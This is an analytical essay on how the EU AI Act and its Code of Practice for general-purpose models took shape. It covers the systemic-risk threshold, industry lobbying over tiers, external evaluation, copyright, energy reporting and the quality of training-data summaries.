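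In 2023 the rule seemed aimed at one or two American companies, but it now covers dozens of models. Any company that agreed to the tier because it expected to stay below the threshold was taking a risk, since training a model with 10^25 operations gets cheaper every year. If the Commission raises the threshold, as France presumably hoped, many models will lose their extra duties without any change to Article 55.

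The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of danger. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI*, noted soon after the December deal that systemic risks are hard to match with highly capable models. A moderately capable model that millions of people rely on could do more harm than a stronger one with few users. Genna adds that the legal definition is close to circular, because a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches the most advanced models. He concludes that the Commission has enough discretion to run an industrial policy by deciding which models count. Because it can use that discretion to include or exempt a model, providers have a reason to keep lobbying it.

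### Whether the tiers were a win for industry

Industry was divided over whether the rules should have tiers. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a large trade association for technology companies, wrote on 18 October that any requirements for foundation models should focus on sharing information and helping other companies to comply. This is fairly close to what Article 53 requires for ordinary models, apart from the duties on copyright and training content, but far from what Article 55 requires for the most capable ones. Stanford's researchers reported that model developers within the association were arguing against a two-tier regime.

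DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, made a similar complaint in *AI Act: Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control*. It objected to labelling models "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria that had no clear link to risk, and it had a point about the criteria. But these complaints indicate that the industry was trying to prevent an upper tier and had not designed it.

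Smaller developers had different interests. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI criticized Parliament's text as "one size fits all" because it treated a powerful new model the same as a slightly adjusted copy of an old one. Stability AI argued that a large company with a compliance department might manage the duties, but independent researchers could not. Stricter rules for more powerful models would answer much of that objection.

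Supporters of tiers from outside industry made almost the same argument. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, wrote that tiers would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". According to Stanford's researchers, several civil society groups also favoured a tiered approach, though they wanted firm requirements for foundation models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements for foundation models too. Its members often build on other companies' models, so duties for the developers of those models would help them.

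The two tiers were therefore a compromise. Spain, the Commission, Parliament's negotiators and some civil society groups accepted or wanted them, while Google, two trade associations and three large governments opposed them. Microsoft would accept an upper tier as long as there was no lower one. The tiers were probably not simply a concession to the largest developers, since so many of those developers' representatives fought them.

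The contents of the lower tier are better evidence that industry won. A law with two tiers could have kept a basic duty for every provider to assess risks and added stricter duties for the most capable models. Even the Spanish plan of October required every provider to evaluate its model and let downstream companies test it. The final text mainly required providers outside the upper tier to write documentation, publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. Genna called the documentation duties reasonable and no significant obstacle to developing models.

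The lower tier's light requirements most helped companies whose models stayed below the threshold, including European start-ups and makers of small or specialised models. Google and Microsoft also benefited for their smaller models. For their largest models, they avoided requirements on independent experts, data governance and registration, but still had to assess risks and test and secure the models. They also had to report serious incidents, which Parliament had never asked for.

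## Leaving the detail to a code of practice

Article 55 gives almost no detail on how a provider should test a model or reduce its risks. Legislators left those questions to a code of practice. The code could therefore bring back the independent testing that Parliament had lost in 2023, or reduce duties that had survived the negotiations to very little, and both happened to some extent.

### What a company gains by signing

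Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on the code to show that it meets its duties until there is a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write and the EU formally recognises. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The code gives no such presumption, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). The final safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, also states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the AI Office could find that a company had broken the law even if it had kept every promise in the code.

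The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way. Together with the AI Board, which represents the national governments, it has confirmed that the code is adequate, so a signatory has to show that it followed the code's methods but doesn't have to defend them. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. This gives them regular contact with their supervisor now that the drafting is over.

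A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a senior Commission official until 2025, and Amin Oueslati, who works at the non-profit The Future Society, interpret this as requiring methods as effective as the code's, which would take a lot of work to demonstrate. That may be too strict, because "adequate" could mean less than "equally effective". Nemitz and Oueslati also predict that American courts will treat a refusal to follow the code as a lack of reasonable care when an AI model causes harm. If so, refusing to sign could become expensive even for a company that cares little about the AI Office.

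The Commission also had a fallback under Article 56, which lets it write binding common rules if no code is finished in time or the AI Office finds the code inadequate. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to "underplay its hand", since it could adopt the code, or a stricter version, even if no company signed. The 2026 amendment removed one of the routes they had in mind, giving the code general validity, and the Commission is not obliged to write common rules.

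### What is left of self-regulation

The EU's code is very different from the codes that France, Germany and Italy proposed in their non-paper, which would have replaced legal duties, and from the voluntary commitments that Microsoft's staff had recommended to Kim van Sparrentak. A company that abandons the EU's code still has to comply with Article 55 and can be fined, whereas a company that abandons a purely voluntary code risks only its reputation.

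Under the code, companies still make most of the first decisions themselves. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, has ten commitments. A provider first writes a framework explaining how it will manage risk. Before it releases a model, it identifies the systemic risks, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and hold the model back if necessary. By the time the model goes on the market, the provider must give the AI Office a report justifying its decision, although the AI Office can accept an interim report and allow up to 15 more working days for the full one.

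The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin, but the chapter sets no common limit. Under an earlier version, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, each risk would have had a tier at which it became unacceptable. Providers would have used "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, following any guidance from the AI Office. Officials could then have seen whether OpenAI's limits were looser than Google's, which is harder now that each company may use a different scale.

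Much also depends on the word "appropriate", which appears throughout the chapter. Under the chapter's glossary, a provider can meet that standard by following best practice, defined as whatever the providers of such models accept as best. A company could therefore sometimes comply by doing what its competitors do. The drafters limited this by requiring evaluations and risk estimates to be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice.

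The AI Office can check some of the work because it receives the framework and model reports without redactions, unless national security law prevents this. Each report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, so officials don't have to rely entirely on the company's summary of its results. However, the office may not have enough staff to read it all.

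### The drafters and the participants

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024 to write the code in four working groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the matter. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they described themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". They included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine learning researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament.

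*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry lobby paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, describes the working groups differently, as "led by members of civil society". Most of the leaders came from universities and research institutes, so the description is poor, but it suggests that whoever wrote the paper did not think the drafters were on industry's side.

About 1,000 people took part. The drafters received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They also met representatives of national governments and of Parliament, and held separate workshops for providers.

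The dispute over access centres on those workshops. The fullest account is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl that relies on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. At the workshops, providers could discuss the text directly with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies invited, nearly half of the total, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend and, according to the group's sources, never received the minutes that the organisers had promised to share.

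Everyone else could attend only working group meetings and large plenary sessions. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During meetings they had no chat, could not unmute themselves, and could react only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked the organisers for the full list of participants but did not get it, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked the people up afterwards to find possible allies. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders eventually walked out.

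Google, by contrast, thought the process was unfair to model developers. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" them. It was right about the number of participants, since providers made up less than a tenth of the organisations involved. But the chairs wrote the text and did not put it to a vote, so speaking to them directly probably gave a participant more influence than having many allies in a plenary. Numbers clearly mattered in the vote on questions, but even there, according to the campaigners' sources, officials sometimes avoided the controversial ones.

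The workshops are easier to defend than the missing minutes, because drafters can hardly judge whether a test is feasible without asking the people who would run it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. That denial does not fit well with the Commission's own announcement of the last drafting round, which offered dedicated workshops to providers and national governments. It also said the chairs planned further workshops for civil society and downstream companies, so the Commission may have meant that every group would eventually have its own channel. Civil society did get a workshop, but only after the third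 draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

Nemitz and Oueslati make the more serious charge that, in the final weeks, a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and were the only participants allowed to see the latest version of the text. They don't name the companies or describe the meetings. If they are right, those companies could still object to specific sentences after 30 March, the deadline for other participants' written comments on the third draft.

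### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired outside consultants to help run the process. The French consultancy Wavestone led the group, which also included the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the code would cover:

- Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while the drafting was under way.
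- Accenture, which sells services based on the large developers' AI, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

Insiders said the consultants dealt with participants and communications, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The consultants did not write the code. Their summarising matters most here because thirteen part-time experts could not easily have read more than a thousand submissions closely, and whoever condensed them had some say in which objections stood out. But no distorted summary has come to light, and the chairs heard from many participants directly.

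Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but might be politically problematic. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a commercial interest in the rules. The Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

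No decision on the complaint appears to be public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three inquiries into AI under way in 2026, none of them about the consultants. One concerns the code, but it is about the reporting of energy use and began with a complaint from a member of Parliament.

### How the safety chapter changed

Unequal access doesn't show whose wording the drafters accepted. But unlike the trilogue negotiators, the drafters of the code published three drafts before the final version, and the second includes notes explaining why they changed the first.

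| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list of systemic risks | On a list for "potential consideration" | An example that providers must draw on when they look for risks |
| External evaluation before release | In certain cases, and a provider could justify not having one | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Required, with two exceptions |
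| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary to assess and reduce risks | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risks |
| Performance indicators | Many, in provisional form | None | None |
| Staff who report risks | A separate commitment | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture |

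#### Discrimination and the list of risks

The second draft named five systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Discrimination included, for example, a model's unfair treatment of certain groups that carries over into many products built on it. Signatories would only have to consider the risks on a second list, such as invasions of privacy.

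Google and Microsoft both asked for discrimination to be moved to the optional list. They used identical words, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers the two companies had sent to national governments. The matching wording suggests that they either coordinated or copied from a common source, perhaps a trade association. The third draft made the change they wanted.

This is one of the closest matches between a request and a text in the history of these rules. However, the drafters gave their own reason in the third draft, where they wrote that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, quoted this passage in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and replied that existing laws do not deal with the risks to fundamental rights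 that come from the models themselves. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

The final chapter did not restore discrimination to the main list of four risks, but it strengthened the process for finding other risks. Signatories must now start from five broad types of risk, including those to fundamental rights, and draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups had complained that the third draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information, "rather than indicating where investigation should start". The final text largely meets that objection.

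In practice, the code still requires less of providers on discrimination than on the four named risks. A provider has to look for it, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. It then avoids the further steps, including outside evaluation, because external evaluators assess only the named risks and any others the provider has identified. Van der Geest had asked what "foreseeable" meant in the third draft and who would decide. Under the final text, the provider still decides first, although the AI Office can now ask why discrimination is missing from the provider's list.

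#### External evaluation

When the code's drafters brought back the outside testing that legislators had dropped in 2023, companies objected that the matter had already been settled. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* says the second draft revived ideas that were "debated and rejected during the legislative process". That is fairly accurate for outside testing.

According to the notes in the second draft, providers feared that there were too few qualified evaluators, that requiring external assessment would be burdensome, and that it could turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. The drafters responded by specifying when an external assessment was appropriate and letting a provider explain why it could not arrange one.

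The third draft tightened the rule again. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted" overall since the first version, but welcomed a change that would make it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

Both sides then tried again. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the German register, proposed that the code encourage external assessment instead of requiring it, and only if a model posed new risks, the provider lacked its own experts, and qualified outsiders were available. The think tank interface wanted external assessment by default, exempting a provider only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody suitable.

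The final version is much closer to interface's proposal. A provider must have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the provider started looking early but could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days, which matches the four weeks interface suggested. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If Google had proposed the four weeks, campaigners would probably cite the match as proof of its influence. The drafters may have followed interface's suggestion or simply thought four weeks was reasonable.

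The second exception is for models that are at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been through the code's full assessment or have been on the market before July 2025. A company could therefore skip outside testing of a new model because it resembles an older one that nobody outside the company had tested, provided there is no other reason to doubt the older model's safety. This probably helps companies that release modest updates more than it helps those at the frontier, whose new models are usually more capable than anything sold in mid-2025.

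Evaluators must not depend financially on the provider, although the provider still chooses them. After release, the provider must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. An indicator in the second draft had allowed a 60-day notification period. For signatories, these terms reverse part of what Microsoft gained on independent experts in 2023.

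#### Public transparency

The public lost more between the second draft and the final chapter. The second draft would have had signatories publish their frameworks and model reports "at a minimum", leaving out details that were dangerous or commercially sensitive. The final chapter requires only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A provider can also skip publication for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The AI Office sees the full documents, but journalists, researchers and competitors mostly do not.

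Companies had requested this. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* called the transparency requirements excessive and a security risk, and objected to having to release reports every six months. Providers must still update the reports on their most capable models at least that often, unless little has changed, but they send the updates to the AI Office.

The same paper objected to the key performance indicators, which the third draft dropped. The objection had some merit, because some of the indicators measured little more than paperwork. One measured the percentage of commitments that had a written procedure, with a target of 100 percent. Others would have been more useful, such as a 30-day limit for giving outside evaluators access to a released model.

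Protection for staff who report risks also shrank. The second draft had a full commitment on whistleblowing, with reporting channels and safeguards against dismissal. The final version lists not retaliating against staff as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still applies alongside the code, so the loss is smaller than it looks from the drafts alone.

The rules on serious incidents became stricter. The second draft required providers to report "without undue delay" but set no deadline in days. The final chapter gives them two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights law. The second draft had left that last category out of the incidents providers should focus on finding.

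### Lobbying pressure and the wording of the Act

The defence of the narrower list starts from the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A small, outdated model can discriminate at least as easily as an advanced one. On this view, the drafters had to concentrate on dangers that grow with a model's capabilities, such as help with building weapons, and leave biased recruitment software to the rules on high-risk uses, and they would have done so without any lobbying.

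It is a reasonable reading, but not the only one. The Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights, and recital 110, which the code cites, includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that deserve attention. The chairs had put discrimination on the main list in December 2024. The Act's wording did not change between then and March 2025, so it cannot fully explain why they changed their minds. They may have received better legal advice or been persuaded by comments, possibly including Google's and Microsoft's.

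The drafters also did not always choose the narrowest reading of the Act. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that harmful manipulation, too, was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and should become optional, but the drafters kept it on the main list. The paper correctly pointed out that recital 114 allows either internal or external testing, but the drafters still required external testing. The Act's wording explains the Code's approach to publication better than lobbying does, because Article 55 contains no duty to publish anything.

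That paper is a useful test because it requested many specific changes to the third draft. The drafters did not adopt its requests on external testing and manipulation. The paper also proposed removing the suggested qualifications for a company's own testers, such as a PhD, but the final chapter kept these as indications, alongside alternatives like three years' relevant experience. The drafters did drop the separate assessment for each new model early in development, which the paper had opposed, and replaced it with a yearly review of the provider's framework. The paper also proposed limiting tests in several languages to those a provider says it supports, and the final text does not mention languages. Its request to end reporting on near-misses was partly met. Providers must still report patterns linked to a serious incident, which can include near-misses, but do not have to report every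 near-miss separately. These mixed results suggest that the drafters considered the requests one at a time.

The drafters left direct evidence that providers influenced a few of the changes. In their notes to the second draft, they say providers worried that having to submit a model report before release might suggest that they needed approval. "To address this", the drafters made the report due on the day the model goes on the market. They give a similar explanation for making the rule on external assessment more flexible. Hardly any evidence in the record of the 2023 negotiations is as clear. The notes don't describe lobbying outside the official process, though, and they cover only the changes between the first and second drafts, which came before the change on discrimination.

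By early 2025 companies had another way to apply pressure, because a voluntary code looks like a failure if the largest developers refuse to sign it. Meta said in February that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had begun to measure the code's success by these signatures, which let companies demand concessions in return. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". After criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would create no "extra burden". Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission in April 2025.

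Companies had leverage, but it was limited because the legal duties applied whether or not they signed the code. After March, the drafting restored some of the attention to discrimination that earlier changes had removed, and outside evaluation remained compulsory, so the final text doesn't seem to be the result of a simple surrender in the last weeks. The public drafts can't fully settle the question, because nobody has published the version that Nemitz and Oueslati say American companies saw early. That version may have been stricter than the one the Commission released in July.

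Companies also pushed harder on copyright than on safety. A non-profit employee who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

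## Copyright, training data and energy use

Copyright rules provoked strong resistance because they affect how companies obtain training data. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that BusinessEurope, a large employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the code in a paper for the Swedish ministry responsible for AI. The argument began in 2023, when Parliament proposed that developers of generative models disclose their use of copyrighted material. Parliament also wanted developers of all foundation models to measure and limit the energy their models use, and the largest companies objected to that too.

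A 2019 EU copyright directive already allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rightsholder has opted out. AI developers rely on this exception. A newspaper can opt out through its website's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should leave alone. But developers train their models in private, so the newspaper can't easily find out whether they respected the opt-out.

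### What developers asked for in 2023

Google and Microsoft asked national governments to remove the disclosure duty. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes papers in which Microsoft called the duty "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta thought the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, also wanted no copyright provisions in the Act.

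*AI Act Under Threat from Pointless Copyright Demands*, a post on the technology industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, argued that developers would sometimes have to summarise "half the internet" and that publishers already had enough control. Radio France and the broadcaster TF1, for example, had blocked OpenAI from using their content for training, and some publishers had already negotiated agreements with developers.

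The practical complaint had some merit, because copyright arises automatically and nobody keeps a complete register of protected works. The point about opt-outs was weaker. Radio France blocked OpenAI in 2023, but that did not show what OpenAI had copied earlier or whether Radio France's programmes were in a dataset collected by someone else.

Disclosure was also legally risky for developers, because rightsholders had sued Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta and could use a description of the training data to help prove their case. Stanford researchers had found that many developers disclosed especially little about copyrighted data and energy use, so Parliament was asking for a large change in both areas.

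Microsoft wanted the law to focus on "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact". The difference matters because a model can use less electricity for each answer while its total consumption rises, if enough people start using it. Google and Meta also objected to the proposed energy reporting.

### What the Act requires

EUR-Lex carries Parliament's text, which differs from the adopted Act on all three subjects.

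| Subject | Parliament's Article 28b | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | None | Every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs (Article 53(1)(c)) |
| Training summary | Public, for generative models only, covering the use of copyrighted data | Public, for every general-purpose AI model, covering all training content (Article 53(1)(d)) |
| Energy | Design models to use less energy and fewer resources once standards exist, and make consumption measurable | Record known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation, which is not public |

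Developers asked for Parliament's copyright disclosure duty to be dropped, but the final rules kept it and also required a copyright policy, a duty that did not come from Parliament. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the tiered plan that the Council was considering in October 2023 would have made providers show how they followed copyright law and let rightsholders opt out. MLex reported that Spain was sceptical of Parliament's disclosure duty. Governments may have seen the policy as an alternative to disclosure.

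The duty to have a copyright policy mainly changes enforcement, since developers already had to respect opt-outs. Without it, a photographer who suspected a breach would have to sue, but the AI Office can now ask for the policy and the Commission can fine a provider that has none.

The training summary covers more than Parliament had asked for, but because developers describe all their content, they don't have to work out which parts are under copyright. The recitals also limit how much detail developers must give, which made a list of every book unlikely. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", as quoted in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). France also obtained its reference to business secrecy in a recital on copyright.

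Developers did better on energy. Legislators dropped the duties to design for lower energy consumption and to measure other environmental effects. They kept a duty to "track, document, and report" energy consumption, as the legal scholar Hacker (2023) described it in a commentary on the December deal. This is close to Microsoft's request to leave out "environmental impact", although Microsoft wanted the text to refer to efficiency and the Act refers to consumption.

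Parliament's version was also weaker than it looks. The duty to reduce consumption would not have applied until standards bodies had published the relevant standards, and Article 28b did not require providers to publish their energy figures either. Keeping the figures confidential was therefore not a retreat from Parliament's text, but it does prevent outsiders from comparing the energy use of different models.

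### How the code's copyright chapter changed

Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy but gives little detail about its contents, so the drafters of the code had to decide what it should include. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) quotes or describes the relevant parts of the first draft, and the European Commission published the third draft in March 2025.

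| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the collector's crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Piracy websites | Encouragement to avoid sites on a Commission watch list | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise as piracy domains | A commitment to exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale |
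| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts to comply | Best efforts to comply | A commitment to comply with suitable protocols |
| Infringing output | Reasonable measures to reduce the risk | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model memorises and repeats protected works | Proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it |

#### Datasets from third parties

Developers had their clearest success on third-party datasets, which can let a company train on a newspaper's articles without ever crawling its website. Google and Microsoft complained that due diligence would force them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof", according to lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory saw.

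Both the first and third drafts asked only for "reasonable" diligence on this point, though the campaigners treat the third as a big concession. The first draft merely encouraged companies to request information from the seller. The third extended the measure to datasets that companies obtained without a contract, but it narrowed what they had to ask. They no longer had to ask whether the collector had respected opt-outs in general, only whether its crawlers had obeyed robots.txt.

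The drafters made the larger concession later, when they deleted the measure. The final chapter has five measures, one fewer than the third draft, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. It says only that copyright law still applies to content scraped by third parties. Rightsholders can still go to court, but signatories make no specific promise to check where such data came from. The deletion gave Google and Microsoft what they wanted, though others had also asked for changes. COMMUNIA, which defends the public domain and users' rights, had wanted an exception for most freely licensed datasets.

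#### Crawling and piracy

The rest of the chapter became stricter in the final round. Freshfields, another law firm, found that the drafters had replaced "best efforts" with unqualified commitments. Signatories must also deal with rightsholders' complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, a standard absent from the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati say that a few American companies saw the text privately in those weeks. If so, that access did not prevent these changes.

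Corporate Europe Observatory also overstates one loss when it says that a ban on infringing uses of a model had shrunk to "reasonable efforts" by the third draft. That draft contained both the ban and the "reasonable efforts" wording, and the final chapter still requires providers to prohibit such uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users.

The rule on piracy websites became firmer but is still narrow. The first draft referred to the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List, and COMMUNIA pointed out that the list records allegations by interested parties and has no legal effect. The third draft therefore relied on courts and public authorities to identify such sites. Swedish rightsholders warned in Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had recognised as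 one. This gap remains in the final text, and it matters because court cases are slow and new sites appear quickly.

The final version drops the exemption for sites with substantial legitimate uses, which makes the rule slightly broader. But the infringement must be persistent and "on a commercial scale". Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, objected that this treats non-commercial piracy as acceptable.

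The final measure on piracy websites also covers only crawling. Downloading pirated books may still break copyright law, but it would not break this commitment. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books that includes at least two of the group's own. The group also cites the view of the non-profit Open Future that the code's third draft left out the downloading of pirated books.

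### Rightsholders as a lobby

The dispute was partly between businesses. The Disruptive Competition Project accused publishers of seeking disclosure only to earn more from their content, and legislators of giving in "to keep them happy". The accusation comes from the other side's lobby, but publishers did want payment, and knowing what a developer had copied would help them negotiate. Their financial interest doesn't make disclosure a bad policy.

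This also affects Corporate Europe Observatory's counts of lobby meetings. A meeting with a publishers' association would have counted towards the share held with industry and trade associations, even if the publishers were asking for stricter rules on AI developers.

Rightsholders wanted different things. A large media company can sell access to its archive, but an individual novelist has little bargaining power. The European Writers' Council wanted developers to list every copyrighted title they had used. "They never asked, and now we have to prove they used it," said Nicole Pfister Fetz, the council's secretary general. Its honorary president, Nina George, said that without such a list, writers could neither file complaints nor check whether developers had respected their opt-outs.

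Civil society groups sided with model providers on some questions and with rightsholders on others. At an early meeting on the code, some joined providers in opposing the measure on infringing output, which they said went beyond the Act. COMMUNIA worried that filters meant to stop copying would also block lawful uses such as parody and quotation. Objections to relying on robots.txt put civil society on the side of rightsholders. Only a website's owner can set this file, and the owner often doesn't hold the copyright. The owner also can't use it to refuse AI training by every crawler while allowing other uses. The file does little for music or film, which people mostly distribute by other means.

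Fortune (2025) reported that major copyright holders said the third draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to rightsholders whose work the crawlers find. The drafters later tightened the rules on crawling, so this criticism doesn't accurately describe the final chapter, though the copyright holders are unlikely to have welcomed the deletion of the measure on third-party data.

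Rightsholders had more success with the Act than with the code. They won two binding duties against the wishes of much larger companies, which suggests that technology firms were easier to resist when another organised industry opposed them. The duties probably also drew support because many politicians thought authors deserved to know how companies used their work.

### What developers publish about training data

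The training summary depends heavily on its template, a six-page form that the European Commission released with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), nine days before the duties began. The Commission says that more than 430 organisations and individuals answered a consultation on general-purpose AI in 2024. But officials completed the template in private, and Blankvoort and colleagues could not find out why officials had included some questions and left out others. This makes a company's request much harder to trace into the template than into the code.

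The form asks providers to identify the model, describe their data sources and explain how they handled opt-outs and illegal content. The sources include public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data generated by other AI models. Providers must name the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, with a lower limit for small companies. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether this meant 10 percent overall or 10 percent for each type of content, and that companies could use the ambiguity to disclose less.

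Critics of the template also had some influence on it. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the Commission adopted the organisation's categories of data sources and much of its reasoning about who needs the information. However, the Commission chose broad ranges instead of the exact figures that Open Future had proposed for the size and composition of datasets. That suited developers who wanted to keep their methods secret, though the Act's recitals had already pointed towards less detail.

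For months the largest developers published nothing that resembled the form. OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only very brief descriptions of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model with a similar structure. Microsoft had answered a question about public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

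More summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. Five days after it began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported many additional summaries. The lab, a Dublin research group that includes two of the three researchers behind the earlier study, had found 80 by early December. Even Meta, which refused to sign the code, has published some. The legal duty had already existed for a year, so the timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered.

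AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). The ranges below cover the models graded so far.

| Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | B+ to A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
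| Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral | C | C |
| xAI | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
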